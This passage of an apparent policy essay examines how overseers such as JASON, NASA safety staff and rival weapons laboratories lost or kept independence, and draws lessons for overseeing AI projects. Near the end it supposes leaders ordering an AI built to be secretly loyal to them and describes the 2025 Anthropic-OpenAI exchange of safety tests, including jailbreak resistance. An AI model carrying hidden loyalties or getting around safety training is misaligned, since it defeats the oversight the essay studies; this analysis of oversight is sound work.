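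DARPA would not discuss the membership dispute publicly, so most of the public account comes from JASON. Schwitters said the group had added biologists, chemists, computer scientists and engineers over the years, but that all had to be distinguished researchers. AIP reported that Rush Holt, a physicist in Congress, argued that JASON's advice would lose its objectivity if the Pentagon picked its members. He was probably right, but a group that elects its own members can also reject people for bad reasons, and outsiders can't tell whether these three fell short of its standard.

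On May 10, JASON signed a $3.3 million contract with the Pentagon office that oversees DARPA. The dispute had delayed some research, but JASON did not have to admit the three.

### The Pentagon's cancellation

By 2019, the office that rescued JASON in 2002 had become part of the Pentagon's research and engineering branch, run by former NASA Administrator Michael Griffin. On March 28 of that year, three days before JASON's contract expired, the Pentagon canceled its search for a new contract.

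According to the cancellation letter, Griffin's branch now needed one study instead of several, so another open-ended contract "does not make economic sense at this time". A Pentagon spokeswoman said the department still wanted independent advice and was trying to get full value from taxpayers' money, Defense News reported.

The explanation makes some sense for Griffin's branch alone, but it doesn't account for the other agencies, which ordered and paid for about 15 studies a year under the same contract. A person familiar with the program told Defense One that JASON could not operate with only one study. The Pentagon would have saved a few million dollars in overhead while asking for $9 billion more for research and engineering.

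Steven Aftergood of the Federation of American Scientists suspected that JASON's bluntness was the real reason for the cancellation. He told NPR that its members offered "the opposite of cheerleading" and that the department might have tired of paying for it. A former intelligence official told Defense News that people were imagining a plot. The official had come across only one JASON study in more than a decade and said its findings "didn't really represent reality". Loren DeJonge Schulman, a former Pentagon official, asked who had used the group's work. Aftergood's explanation remains a guess, because nobody has produced evidence that a particular study provoked the cancellation.

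JASON had money only until the end of April. On April 25 the NNSA, which wanted several studies from the group, offered it an eight-month contract starting June 1 (Physics World, *Last-minute intervention saves JASON government advisory panel from closure*, 2019). On May 3, members of both parties and both houses of Congress wrote that the cancellation could damage national security (Aftergood, *Congress Members Speak Up for JASONs*, 2019). That December, Congress told the Pentagon to make a new arrangement with JASON. Legislators expected a different office, acquisition and sustainment, to manage it (Federation of American Scientists, 2019).

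The Federation of American Scientists reported that the Pentagon then requested no money for JASON in its next budget, and that the House added $3 million for overhead. In the meantime, the NNSA kept the group going for another year.

JASON wrote its 2019 plutonium letter during this period, when it depended on the NNSA for its survival and the NNSA wanted to build pit factories. Despite the suspicious timing, JASON may have meant what it wrote. In the same letter, JASON criticized the NNSA for neglecting research on plutonium aging, and in 2026, with a Pentagon contract again, it still favored having some ability to make pits.

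### JASON from 2021 to 2026

In early 2021 the Pentagon gave MITRE, the only bidder, a contract worth up to $47 million to manage JASON and its studies. By 2026 agencies had committed $52.3 million under it (HigherGov, 2026), or nearly $10 million a year, and the Pentagon decided that March to raise the limit. Much of the money pays for administration. One order for managing the program from March 2026 to February 2027 is worth $7 million (HigherGov, 2026).

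The contract covered studies of satellite networks, cybersecurity, unusual sensors, pulsed power and plutonium aging. In 2021 JASON also examined Havana syndrome, the mysterious illnesses among American diplomats, and found no compelling evidence that a directed-energy weapon had caused them.

The contract's public description doesn't list AI among its topics, but the list is incomplete and most of JASON's work is secret. JASON had already studied AI. In a 2017 report for the Pentagon, it judged deep neural networks, the technology behind today's leading models, still immature in reliability and hard to verify. It has also published *Artificial Intelligence for Health and Health Care*.

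The contract was due to expire on August 27, 2026. In May the Pentagon began looking for a replacement for MITRE as manager. It planned to consider only university-affiliated or government-funded research centers because it wanted unbiased research. The Pentagon does not seem to have announced a successor contract, but the management order suggests that it expected JASON to continue into 2027.

### How much JASON has to lose

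One explanation for JASON's independence is that its members have permanent jobs elsewhere. If a sponsor stops hiring them, they lose only some interesting summer work and a modest fee.

The experience of Drell and the geophysicist Raymond Jeanloz supports this. Both sat on an NNSA advisory committee that the agency disbanded in 2003, after they had written articles questioning its interest in a new nuclear "bunker buster". Jeanloz told Physics Today that some senior NNSA staff had complained about committee members' articles, though he wasn't sure that this was why the committee ended. But the NNSA could not keep the two men out of JASON, and within a few years both were on the JASON study team checking the agency's work on plutonium.

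In 2019 JASON was about a month from running out of money. Members who want it to survive therefore have a reason to keep its customers happy, even if they don't need the pay. Some may also value their access to secrets, or their ties to the weapons laboratories, more than the pay.

Having several customers seems to have protected JASON at least as much as tenure did. When DARPA withdrew, another Pentagon office became the sponsor, and when that arrangement failed, the NNSA took over because it wanted studies of its own. Tenure made it easier for members to refuse DARPA's candidates, but JASON would probably have closed if nobody else had wanted its advice. A safety board whose only customer was one AI project would have a harder time finding another sponsor.

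### Answering only the questions it is paid to answer

JASON can investigate a program only when someone orders a study, even if the program looks dangerous, and whoever orders the study can leave out awkward questions. The Los Alamos Study Group complained that JASON's review of the weapons-maintenance program did not cover which projects were essential or worth their cost, because the Energy Department had not asked. Similarly, the space shuttle's software checkers missed the error on Endeavour when the shuttle program limited their search.

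Congress can get around this by ordering the study, as it did for all three reviews of plutonium aging. But lawmakers must first know there is something to ask about. In 2003 a campaign group had to bring the matter to a senator. JASON reported in 2006, 2019 and 2026. Between the first two reports, the laboratories let the research fall behind, and JASON was not there to object. The Board's resident inspectors, by contrast, write reports every week whether or not anyone has asked for them.

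JASON is also slow. Congress ordered the latest plutonium study in its spending act for fiscal 2024, and JASON took until March 2026 to finish it. That pace is tolerable for plutonium, which changes over decades, but AI developers may release several generations of models while a study like that is under way.

Still, JASON suits some questions about AI very well. It could spend a summer testing whether the argument for a project's main safety method holds up, much as it checked the laboratories' estimates for plutonium. Congress has already given it a broad enough mandate by telling the Pentagon to consult it on "existential and technologically-amplified threats". A fixed budget for topics it chooses would let members start such a study without waiting for a sponsor, but they would still need the project's permission to see its models.

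## How overseers lose independence

An overseer can keep its members, budget and access but become a weak check because its members have come to see the program the way its managers do. Sociologists have described more than one way this can happen. Philip Selznick's 1949 book on the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) gives the classic account of one, and Diane Vaughan's 1996 book on the loss of Challenger describes another.

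### Co-optation at the TVA

The federal government set up the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) in 1933 to build dams, generate electricity and develop a poor region of the South. Philip Selznick found that the agency won over people who already had power there by letting the region's agricultural colleges, and the farm interests allied with them, run much of its farm program. Their support helped protect the new and controversial agency. But the TVA came to share their priorities, favoring better-off farmers and opposing another New Deal agency that was trying to help poor ones.

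Overseers can lose independence through what Selznick called co-optation, in which an organization averts threats by "absorbing new elements into the leadership or policy determining structure" (quoted in Betz, 1964, *Philip Selznick*).

This idea applies only loosely to a safety board, because a program rarely gives its overseers a share in running it. But a similar exchange takes place, in which managers cooperate and share their plans early, and the overseers gradually adopt the program's outlook and priorities. At the TVA, though, much of the influence ran the other way, and the outsiders changed the agency. An overseer that gets close to a program may change it too.

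A later history of the TVA, *Power Plays*, reexamines Selznick's study and puts more weight on political conflict and "ruthless domination". An overseer that has stopped objecting may therefore have lost a political fight rather than been won over.

### Damage that NASA learned to accept

In *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, Vaughan concludes that NASA's decision to launch Challenger was a mistake and not misconduct. Many people believed that managers had knowingly broken safety rules to keep to the launch schedule. Vaughan drew on interviews, testimony and an archive of more than 200,000 NASA and contractor documents, and found that the supposed violations had followed NASA's rules. Schedule pressure still mattered because it shaped what engineers and managers thought was normal.

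She called the process the normalization of deviance, meaning that people come to accept a known departure from safe design because nothing has yet gone wrong. The designers of the shuttle's boosters had not expected hot gas to damage the O-rings that sealed the joints. When engineers found damage after a flight, they first treated it as an increased risk. They then looked for a cause, usually found one specific to that flight, fixed it and declared the risk acceptable. Most launches caused no damage, so the fixes seemed to work. When damage appeared again, the engineers judged it against the damage they had already accepted.

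According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, NASA came to view the O-ring problem as an acceptable risk because the shuttle kept returning. One of the fixes was a heat-resistant putty that served as an extra seal.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes the same pattern in how NASA handled the foam that fell from the shuttle's fuel tank. These were the main steps in the two cases, including some that the Rogers Commission had documented after Challenger:

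| Flight | What happened | What NASA did |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Hot gas eroded an O-ring for the first time, on the shuttle's second flight | Kept flying |
| January 1985 | After three unusually cold nights on the launch pad, gas eroded a primary O-ring and reached its backup | Judged the erosion to be within past experience and gave tests of the effect of cold a low priority |
| April 1985 | Gas burned through a primary O-ring in another joint and damaged the backup | Imposed a formal constraint on launches, then waived it for every later flight |
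| January 1986 | The forecast was for record cold, and the booster's engineers advised a delay | Launched Challenger, which broke apart when a joint failed |
| October 2002 | A large piece of foam fell off and damaged part of a booster | Gave the event a lower rating than similar ones had received |
| November 2002 | The next shuttle was due to launch with the foam problem unsolved | Repeated its earlier reasoning and launched |
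| January 2003 | Foam struck Columbia's left wing | Turned down engineers' requests for pictures of the damage |

In both cases NASA lowered the official rating of the problem before the accident. It had once placed the booster joint in its most serious category, but later demoted it because it considered the second O-ring a backup. In the month before Challenger's launch, it closed the joint problem in its problem-reporting system. Before Columbia's accident, NASA had classed each earlier loss of foam from the bipod ramp, a part of the tank near the shuttle's nose, as an "In-Flight Anomaly". In October 2002 it classed the largest loss yet as only an "action" item, and it twice postponed the deadline for a fix, the second time until after Columbia's flight.

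Foam may have come off on every mission. NASA had expected some damage to the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles from the start and had budgeted for repairs, so it was easy to think of foam loss as a maintenance problem.

Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Rogers Commission, compared launching with known problems to Russian roulette. The Columbia investigators thought the comparison was accurate only in hindsight, because someone playing Russian roulette knows that the next shot could be fatal. NASA's staff considered one launch at a time, and each decision to fly seemed reasonable to them.

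The similarity between the two accidents is weaker support for Vaughan's theory than it looks. Vaughan recounts in *NASA Revisited* (2006) that she joined the investigation's staff and wrote a chapter of its report, so the report does not independently confirm her theory. But NASA's ratings, waivers and postponed repairs are documented, whether or not her theory is right.

Before Challenger, booster engineers had documented their growing worry about the O-rings, but the Columbia investigators found no similar record for foam. An outside overseer could have learned about the O-rings in 1985 by talking to the right engineers. That might not have worked for foam in 2002, because hardly anyone seems to have been alarmed.

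Normalization can mislead even an overseer who is on bad terms with the program, if the overseer relies on the program's own labels. An AI safety board would run the same risk if it saw only the test failures that the developer had marked as serious.

### Safety staff who worked for the program

NASA also had its own safety staff. Some of them were in the meetings where managers discussed the foam that had hit Columbia, but according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, they "simply listened and concurred". Before Challenger's launch, nobody thought to invite safety staff to the teleconference where engineers argued for a delay.

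The Columbia Accident Investigation Board blamed the silence of NASA's safety staff largely on their dependence on the shuttle program. The program bought safety services from NASA's field centers, so it decided how much checking to buy, and the safety staff's jobs depended on its money. One manager at Johnson Space Center represented the center, the program and NASA headquarters at once. This manager oversaw work and was also supposed to assess it independently.

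The safety staff depended on the program for data too. NASA's problem database included foam strikes only if they had been declared anomalies, so a safety analyst who searched it for a trend would have found too few cases. The staff also had little ability to do detailed analysis themselves. In a dispute, the program almost always had more information than they did.

After the foam hit Columbia, engineers wanted pictures to see how badly it had damaged the shuttle. Managers asked them to show first that the pictures were necessary, which was hard to do without the pictures. The engineers estimated the damage with a computer model, but the foam was about 400 times larger than the objects the model was designed for. The safety staff did not step in. The investigators thought NASA had reversed the burden of proof by making engineers prove that the shuttle was unsafe instead of making managers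 prove that it was safe.

Reviewers had repeatedly advised NASA to make its safety oversight more independent. In 1986 the Rogers Commission asked for a safety office with direct authority across the agency, but the office NASA created lacked that authority. In 1990 Congress's auditors found that the field centers' safety offices got most of their money from the activities they were supposed to check. A review team that NASA set up in 1999 also found that the safety organization was not independent enough. In 2002 a task force suggested giving an independent safety group one of three "keys" needed for a launch, so that it could stop any flight.

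### The independent technical authority

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended that NASA take control of the shuttle's technical requirements away from the people responsible for cost and schedule. A new technical authority, funded directly by headquarters, would set the standards and be the only body that could waive them. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly and verify that each shuttle was ready to launch.

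Waivers had become routine at NASA. The agency listed 4,222 shuttle components whose failure could destroy the vehicle and kill the crew, and it had granted waivers for 3,233 of them. It had left more than a third of those waivers unreviewed for ten years.

The power to define an anomaly would have been especially useful in October 2002, when the program gave the foam loss a lower rating. But so few people were worried about foam that engineers in a separate authority might have agreed with the program, even though separation would have removed their reason to keep quiet.

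NASA first gave the new authority to its chief engineer, who delegated it to named engineers responsible for particular systems. In 2006 NASA replaced this arrangement with one that ran through the engineering departments of its field centers. NASA kept the principle that a program should not pay for the people who check it, and later applied that principle to safety and health as well as engineering. The change put the authority closer to people who knew the hardware, but also returned it to the centers that ran the programs.

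The reforms faced a serious test in June 2006, when NASA's chief engineer and its safety chief both opposed launching the shuttle Discovery because foam might still come off the tank. NASA Administrator Michael Griffin overruled them, arguing that the crew could shelter in the space station if the shuttle was damaged. The two officials did not appeal because they thought the foam endangered the shuttle more than the crew. Discovery returned safely.

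The safety staff were clearly no longer silent. Griffin explained his reasons openly, and they took account of the astronauts' lives. But the person making the final decision still also had to finish the space station on time. The safe landing doesn't prove that Griffin was right, because every flight with damaged O-rings before January 1986 had also landed safely.

### Four ways to fail

Losing independence is only part of what can go wrong for an overseer. The four bodies have also had trouble with programs that shut them out or ignored them. It helps to separate these failures, because each leaves different evidence:

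| Failure | Evidence that would show it | Episodes |
|---|---|---|
| The overseer shares the program's outlook | It repeats the program's judgment, and outsiders with the same facts reach a different one | The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel vouched for current flights while foam was hitting the shuttle; JASON urged the government to make plutonium pits in 2019, when its sponsor wanted pit factories |
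| Officials remove the overseer or leave it vacant | Dismissals, canceled contracts, or seats that stay empty | NASA replaced much of the Panel in 2001 and removed the Fairmont facility's director in a day; Presidents left seats empty on the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board; JASON lost sponsors in 2002 and 2019 |
| The program denies it access | Refused requests, unanswered letters, or limits on what it may examine | The Energy Department restricted the nuclear safety board in 2018 and again from 2025; the shuttle program cut short its software checkers' search |
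| The program answers but does not obey | A written agreement with no change afterward | NASA agreed to plan for a longer shuttle life and then planned less; the Energy Department accepted Recommendation 2020-1 and missed its main deadline |

Some of these episodes fit their row only loosely, because NASA's changes of personnel and JASON's advice on pits may have had innocent explanations.

An oversight body is no less independent when officials respond to its recommendations without following them. It can speak freely and be right, and still have no effect. But members who see officials ignore one expensive recommendation after another may become discouraged and start asking only for what they expect to get.

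### Whether co-optation is rare or only quiet

The table has eight episodes in which officials removed an overseer, left an oversight post vacant or limited what an overseer could see. It has only two in which an overseer may have adopted the program's outlook, and only one of those, the Panel's misjudgment of foam, is a strong case.

The comparison is probably unfair, though, because exclusion is easier to see. It leaves letters, canceled contracts and vacant seats, and the people excluded tend to complain. An overseer that has adopted a program's assumptions produces a reassuring report, which outsiders can't easily tell from an accurate report on a safe program. The Panel's mistake about foam became obvious only because a shuttle broke up.

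The fights also tend to involve overseers that were doing their job. Officials have little reason to shut out people who agree with them, so a co-opted body might go for decades without a recorded conflict. Assuming every exclusion leaves a trace, co-optation would be the more common failure if fewer than one in four cases of co-optation came to light. Nobody knows the real proportion, but one in four would be high for something so hard to see.

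One way to look for co-optation before an accident happens is to compare an overseer's findings with those of outsiders who examine the same program. In 1996, the Panel concluded that streamlining the shuttle's workforce had not created unacceptable risks. Three years later, a review team that NASA set up after several close calls found that the program was using past success to justify more risk, and that its culture was "too insular". The Columbia Accident Investigation Board later noted that the Panel's favorable assessment had not lasted.

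The program had changed in those three years, so this reflects less badly on the Panel than it first appears to. The Panel had also warned that the real test would come later, when experienced people had left. It had been less accommodating in the past. In a 1985 report, it told NASA to stop treating the shuttle as an operational vehicle, and NASA ignored it, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board.

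Another test is whether new members are more critical than the people they replace. The Panel became more alarmed after NASA replaced most of its members in 2001. The departing members may have grown too comfortable with the shuttle during their long service. But the shuttle's budget was also getting worse, and most of the new members had already advised the Panel. In a fairer test, the old and new members would judge the same documents separately.

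A high rate of agreement is harder to interpret. For many years, the Energy Department accepted every recommendation from the nuclear safety board. The board may have been persuasive, or the department may just have been polite. The board may also have avoided recommendations it expected the department to reject. One could check for this by looking in drafts for stronger measures that the board's staff proposed and its members dropped.

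Exclusion and co-optation can work together. A group like JASON, which has twice lost a sponsor, may become more cautious even if no one threatens it, and the change would leave no record.

### The case for staying close

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board held up three organizations as models, and all three have checkers who are deeply involved in the work, even though keeping overseers at a distance is an obvious way to prevent co-optation. Two are Navy programs, one for submarine safety and one, Naval Reactors, for nuclear propulsion. The third is the Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit that checks the Air Force's rockets.

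At Naval Reactors, the engineers who own the technical requirements are responsible for safety, rather than a separate watchdog. They know the reactors well, but they do not answer to the program managers on technical matters or depend on them for money. The program's director serves for at least eight years, long enough to outlast much political pressure. When the investigators wrote, the nuclear Navy had operated for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident.

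The Aerospace Corporation follows each rocket from its design requirements through a post-flight review. Before launch, it gives the Air Force a letter stating that it has independently verified that the rocket is ready to fly. The investigators reported that 2.9 percent of launches failed under this system, compared with 14.6 percent in the commercial sector. I would not attribute the whole difference to these checks, because the figures come from a briefing at the corporation's own forum and the Air Force may have been flying more proven rockets. The investigators also chose all three organizations for their success, so they would have missed similar arrangements that failed.

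Still, the examples suggest that money and authority matter more than physical distance. An engineer who works beside the program every day hears about problems that never reach a formal report. The Panel made this argument in 1996, when it asked NASA to keep its staff on the shuttle's work floor. But the Columbia investigators warned that quality inspectors at Kennedy Space Center, who worked within the division that prepared the shuttles, could become too "familiar" with the work they were checking.

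Closeness to a program also affects whose views its managers hear. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers at NASA's Langley Research Center worried about the foam strike and ran landing simulations, but they were on the margins of the shuttle program and their concerns did not reach its managers. A tile expert had an office in the program, and managers accepted his word without question, although he lacked the expertise to judge damage to the reinforced carbon on the front edge of the wing, where the foam had made the hole.

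## Rival developers inside government programs

Besides appointing overseers, the US government has sometimes paid a second organization to do the same work as the first. It has done this for nuclear weapons design, the space shuttle's flight software and crew capsules for the space station.

### Why Los Alamos got a rival

Until 1952, Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, was the only American laboratory designing nuclear explosives. The government then opened a second one at Livermore, California, partly because the physicist Edward Teller and others thought Los Alamos was doing too little to develop a hydrogen bomb. According to the National Academies' *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015), a second laboratory also reduced the risk of groupthink, and its charter was to pursue deliberately different designs.

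Hacker (1993), in *Creating the Nuclear Weapons Laboratory at Livermore*, recounts that the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the weapons program, changed his mind about a second laboratory partly because people were available to staff it. A team from Berkeley had just prepared an experiment at the Livermore site and run it for a 1951 nuclear test. If a government merged all its AI developers and later wanted a rival again, it might not have a team available to staff one.

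Livermore's first few designs failed in 1953 and 1954, to the delight of scientists at Los Alamos, as Bartman recounts in *Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory* (2023). By 1955 its designs were succeeding. In 1956 Teller promised the Navy a one-megaton warhead for submarine missiles within five years, which meant making it less than a tenth the size of any existing one. The Navy deployed Livermore's small warhead in 1960. The two laboratories held more than 50 formal design competitions during the Cold War.

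### How each laboratory checks the other

While the US still tested nuclear weapons, test explosions showed whether a design worked, and the laboratories reviewed each other's work only occasionally. After testing stopped in 1992, the laboratories had to rely much more on computer simulations, which no one could check against a new test.

The laboratories write their simulation programs separately and use different models of the physics. They have more reason to trust their results when both get similar ones, and they look for the cause when the results differ. They had long disagreed about plutonium's equation of state, which describes how the metal behaves at different pressures and temperatures. They tested how well each laboratory's approach fitted the data, which settled some of the disagreements and made their simulations less uncertain.

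Each year the laboratories' directors write letters reporting on the condition of the weapons they are responsible for. Since about 2008, each director has had a team at the other laboratory assess each of those weapons using its own models and programs. The director considers that assessment and a response from the weapon's designers before writing the letter. A 2003 law also requires a "red team" with members from several laboratories to challenge the designers' assumptions.

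Reviewers at a rival laboratory thus know the other laboratory's design in detail, which a rival AI company rarely does. But the director whose weapon they are assessing chooses the issues and receives the findings. The National Academies praise this arrangement because no funding depends on the result, so the scientists can speak more constructively. A director can still leave out an awkward question, as JASON's sponsors can.

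### What the laboratories caught

The best-documented error occurred in the X-ray laser program. In the 1980s Livermore was trying to build a weapon that would use a nuclear explosion to power laser beams that could destroy Soviet missiles. Its scientists believed that a test in December 1983 had produced a working laser. They had measured the beam by how brightly it lit up beryllium reflectors, but the bomb's heat could also make the reflectors glow, and nobody had calibrated them to allow for that.

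Los Alamos measured the laser differently during its own nuclear test in August 1984 and found evidence of little or no laser light. After Livermore reported another success in 1985, Los Alamos physicists ran the missing calibration and confirmed that the reflectors gave false signals. The National Academies credit Los Alamos with showing that the concept was infeasible.

Others had doubts before Los Alamos did. A Livermore scientist had pointed out the problem with the reflectors soon after the 1983 test, and a panel that the White House appointed in 1982 had concluded that the laser was too immature to count as a military technology. But the panel could not run its own nuclear test of the laser, while Los Alamos had the instruments, the staff and a test already planned.

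Los Alamos could also criticize the laser more easily than people at Livermore could. In December 1983 Teller wrote to the President's science adviser that the laser was ready for engineering. Roy Woodruff, who ran nuclear design at Livermore, drafted a correction, but the laboratory's director preferred that he not send it, and he didn't. However, GAO's *Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (1988) reports that Woodruff later briefed the adviser in person, and that he and other Livermore officials had themselves made similarly optimistic statements.

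Los Alamos had also helped spread the optimism. In May 1984, three months before its own test cast doubt on the laser, its staff worked with Livermore's on a plan according to which the laser could reach its brightness goal in the foreseeable future. Rivals who hope to share in a program's budget may be slow to criticize it.

The laboratories also criticized each other's designs for the Reliable Replacement Warhead, which Congress later canceled. Each team presented its objections to Pentagon and NNSA officials at a large meeting. The reviews led to substantive improvements in both designs but caused resentment that had not faded by 2015. The National Academies concluded that the scientists should have had a chance to answer criticisms among themselves first. JASON also reviewed the warhead, and its public summary hinted at unsolved problems, according to the Federation of American Scientists'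 *Reliable Replacement Warhead Is a Symptom, Not the Solution*. The details are secret, so outsiders can't tell whether JASON or the rival designers found more flaws.

Some of the most useful reviewers were outsiders rather than rivals. Sandia, the laboratory responsible for the non-nuclear parts of the weapons, missed a mathematical error in a safety feature despite its internal reviews. A reviewer from Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment who had not worked on weapons systems found the error, and the Air Force made changes to reduce the problem. Another outsider, who knew about nuclear fuel but not weapons, suggested a way to study plutonium aging that both Los Alamos and Livermore adopted. These cases are evidence for including outsiders on an appointed body.

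### Duplication, salesmanship and truce

Running two weapons laboratories costs more than running one. In comments to a commission on the national laboratories, Greg Mello of the Los Alamos Study Group accepted the value of peer review but argued that "excessive duplication" leads laboratories to invent new missions for themselves (Mello, 2014). Washington Monthly reported that some members of a task force on the weapons complex privately favored a merger, which would almost certainly have closed Livermore. One person the magazine quoted gave the usual reply, that people at Livermore are the ones to ask about what is wrong with a Los Alamos facility.

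Competition also rewards salesmanship. In 1984 Teller told the chief US arms negotiator that a single X-ray laser the size of an executive desk could shoot down the whole Soviet land-based missile force, though that version had not undergone a nuclear test. *Laid-Back in the Lab, Maybe, but They Spurred the Weapons Race* (2011), an article about Sybil Francis's research, presents the laboratories' rivalry as a cause of the arms race. Two competing teams on an AI project might similarly each promise the project's leaders a more powerful model.

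I found no clear evidence that the laboratories colluded to hide each other's mistakes, but they did not compete on everything. *Warhead politics*, Francis's thesis, describes an "informal mandate against laboratory duplication". A rule like that saves money, but it leaves fewer problems with two independent answers to compare.

Since 1992 the laboratories have cooperated much more. They share a supercomputer, and Livermore relies on Los Alamos for detonators and plutonium cores. They still deliberately keep their simulation programs separate. But staff now move between them, and the Energy Department has encouraged them to share programs and methods, so some observers worry that the laboratories are becoming too alike.

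The two nuclear weapons laboratories are also losing practice. By 2015, they had gone more than 20 years without a design competition that ended with a prototype. The National Academies expected that within about a decade neither laboratory would have anyone left who had both designed and tested a nuclear weapon. A rival's main advantage over an appointed expert is that it does the work itself, and that advantage fades once it stops.

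### The shuttle's second program

The space shuttle's primary flight software ran on four computers at once. If one computer broke, the others could outvote it, but a mistake in the software would affect all four. Testers could not rule out such a mistake, because running every combination of branches in the code would have taken more than 10,000 years of computer time.

NASA added a second program because an appointed panel reviewing plans for the shuttle's early landing tests concluded that flying without a backup was an unnecessary risk, according to Chevers in *Shuttle Avionics Software Development Trials, Tribulations, and Successes*. In a paper published with his, Terry Humphrey and Charles Price explain that NASA considered having an isolated team write a complete second version, but thought it would cost too much. It chose a simpler backup that could only get the crew safely to orbit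 or back to the ground.

Rockwell led the work on the backup software in California, while IBM wrote the primary software in Houston. The two programs had different operating systems. The backup followed the flight by reading the data that the primary software collected, but it sent nothing back, so an error in the backup could not corrupt the primary. An astronaut could switch control to the backup but not back again.

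The separation was only partial. Both teams worked from the same requirements and used the same programming language, compiler and type of computer. Intermetrics, the company that NASA later hired to check the shuttle's software independently, wrote part of the backup. To save money, the backup's testers reused data from the primary software. In one test case the two programs agreed closely and were both wrong. The error was minor, but afterward the backup team did more analysis of its own.

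Comparing results was also laborious. In the first six months, engineers who ran parts of the backup at two sites spent a lot of time explaining small differences, many of which arose because the sites had started from different data. Comparing two AI models would be harder, since they can give different answers that are both acceptable.

### The launch delay of April 1981

The backup's most famous catch came on the morning of the first shuttle launch. Garman (1981), in *The "Bug" Heard 'Round the World*, traces how the error arose:

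| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About two years before launch | Programmers change the primary software's startup routine. As a side effect, it leaves a future time in a queue that the software uses as a clock. |
| About one year before | They lengthen a delay in the routine to fix another problem. This creates a 1-in-67 chance of a timing error each time the first computer starts. |
| About four months before | The error apparently occurs in a laboratory, but nobody identifies it. |
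| About 30 hours before the planned launch | The first computer starts, and the error occurs. Nearly all the primary software's tasks now run one cycle late. |
| April 10, 20 minutes before the planned launch | The crew and technicians turn on the backup, which cannot synchronize with the primary software. NASA calls off the launch. |
| April 12 | NASA launches the shuttle after restarting the computers. |
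| About eight hours after launch | An IBM analyst works out the cause. |

One task in the primary software had kept its correct timing, so it now seemed to run a cycle early. The backup's designers had programmed it to ignore any data channel with unexpected traffic, to protect it from a failing primary. The backup therefore stopped reading two of the four groups of channels that carried flight data.

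Engineers at first blamed the backup, because the primary software had been running smoothly for 30 hours. They changed their minds only after IBM examined the primary computers' memory. A disagreement between two systems shows that something is wrong, but people still have to find out which one is at fault.

A reviewer would have had little chance of finding this error by reading the code. Garman thought no analysis tool of the time could have connected the startup routine with the timing calculation. The error had a 1 in 67 chance of appearing at each full startup, so testers would have needed about 46 full restarts for an even chance of seeing it once. Most simulations skipped the full startup to save money.

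Catching the error was less valuable than it looks, though, because the error would not have endangered the flight and the two programs' incompatible ways of scheduling tasks helped cause the delay. NASA staff still argued over whether the backup had made the shuttle more reliable overall, since it added complexity and might have served as a "crutch" for the primary software's developers. NASA kept the backup after the test flights because errors were still turning up in the primary software. When Chevers wrote, no crew had needed to use it.

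### Two capsules for the space station

After the shuttle retired in 2011, NASA had to buy seats on Russian spacecraft, eventually for $90 million each. It wanted two American replacements so that they would compete and one could fly if the other could not. In 2014 it gave contracts to Boeing for Starliner and to SpaceX for Crew Dragon, as Smith recounts in *Next Crewed Boeing Starliner Flight Not Until 2028* (2026).

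On Starliner's first crewed flight, in June 2024, parts of its propulsion system failed on the way to the space station and during docking. NASA brought the capsule back empty that September. Its crew, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, stayed on the station for more than nine months and returned on a Crew Dragon.

SpaceX provided a substitute for Boeing's Starliner capsule, but it did not find Boeing's error and was not responsible for inspecting Starliner. Heat and mechanical stress had pushed small valve parts in Starliner's thrusters out of position, and the problem became obvious when thrusters failed in flight. If Starliner had failed suddenly with the crew on board, a second capsule on the ground might not have helped.

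The substitute probably made it easier for NASA to be cautious. An agency with no other way to bring its astronauts home has a strong reason to persuade itself that a damaged capsule is good enough. Similarly, a government that depends on one AI model for important work may find it hard to shut that model down, even if its safety board has found a serious fault. Having another model to use instead could make it easier to act on the finding.

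But in practice NASA has had only one working crew capsule, SpaceX's Dragon. In September 2026, as SpaceX prepared for its 13th regular crew flight, NASA and Boeing said that Boeing's Starliner would not carry people again until 2028. They planned to fly it first without a crew, in December 2026 at the earliest. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel is worried because SpaceX is phasing out Dragon and the Falcon rocket that launches it, according to *NASA Safety Panel Concerned About Artemis IV, Future Access to LEO*. If Dragon retires before Starliner or a SpaceX successor is ready, NASA could again have no American capsule to carry crews to a space station.

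### Putting a rival inside a single AI project

The government created and paid for these three rivalries, so a single AI project could also contain rivals. It could set up two teams with separate managers, training data and code, and let each examine the other's models. The teams would then have the access that rival companies lack and the practical experience that a board might lack.

How much the second team helped would depend on what the project asked it to do. Los Alamos had its own nuclear tests and a motive to prove Livermore wrong. The shuttle's backup software provided a constant comparison with IBM's, but its programmers had no contract to win by finding IBM's mistakes. SpaceX did not examine Starliner but provided a working replacement for it. A project that wanted all of these benefits would have to pay for a second full-sized model and let its builders inspect the first. A smaller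 second model would be cheaper, as the shuttle's simple backup was, and testers could still compare its answers with the main model's. But it probably could not take over the main model's work.

Officials would also have to resist saving money by making the teams more alike. In 1996 and 1997, two teams from the weapons laboratories separately examined every part of the W76 warhead. Instead of repeating the exercise, the government switched to smaller reviews that seemed less cumbersome. Congress has supported competition between the laboratories, which may help explain why both still exist. An AI project's second team would probably need similar political support to keep its funding beyond the first few budgets.

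Even a well-funded second team would mainly protect against honest mistakes. Unlike two companies with different owners, both teams in a government project would ultimately answer to the same leaders. If those leaders wanted the AI to be secretly loyal to them, they could order both teams to build it that way.

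## What AI companies catch in each other's models

Rival AI companies have different owners, but that makes them useful checks only if they look for faults in each other's models. So far, they have mostly tested models that were already being sold.

### The exchange of tests in 2025

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran its own safety tests on the other's models, and both published the results on August 27. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini.

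OpenAI (2025) reached the Claude models through the public API, the connection that paying software developers use, so its staff could question the models but not look inside them. Each company also relaxed some external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests. OpenAI concentrated on four kinds of behavior:

| Behavior | How the Claude models did |
|---|---|
| Following a developer's instructions when a user pushes against them | Slightly better than o3 and clearly better than OpenAI's other models |
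| Resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training | Worse than o3 and o4-mini |
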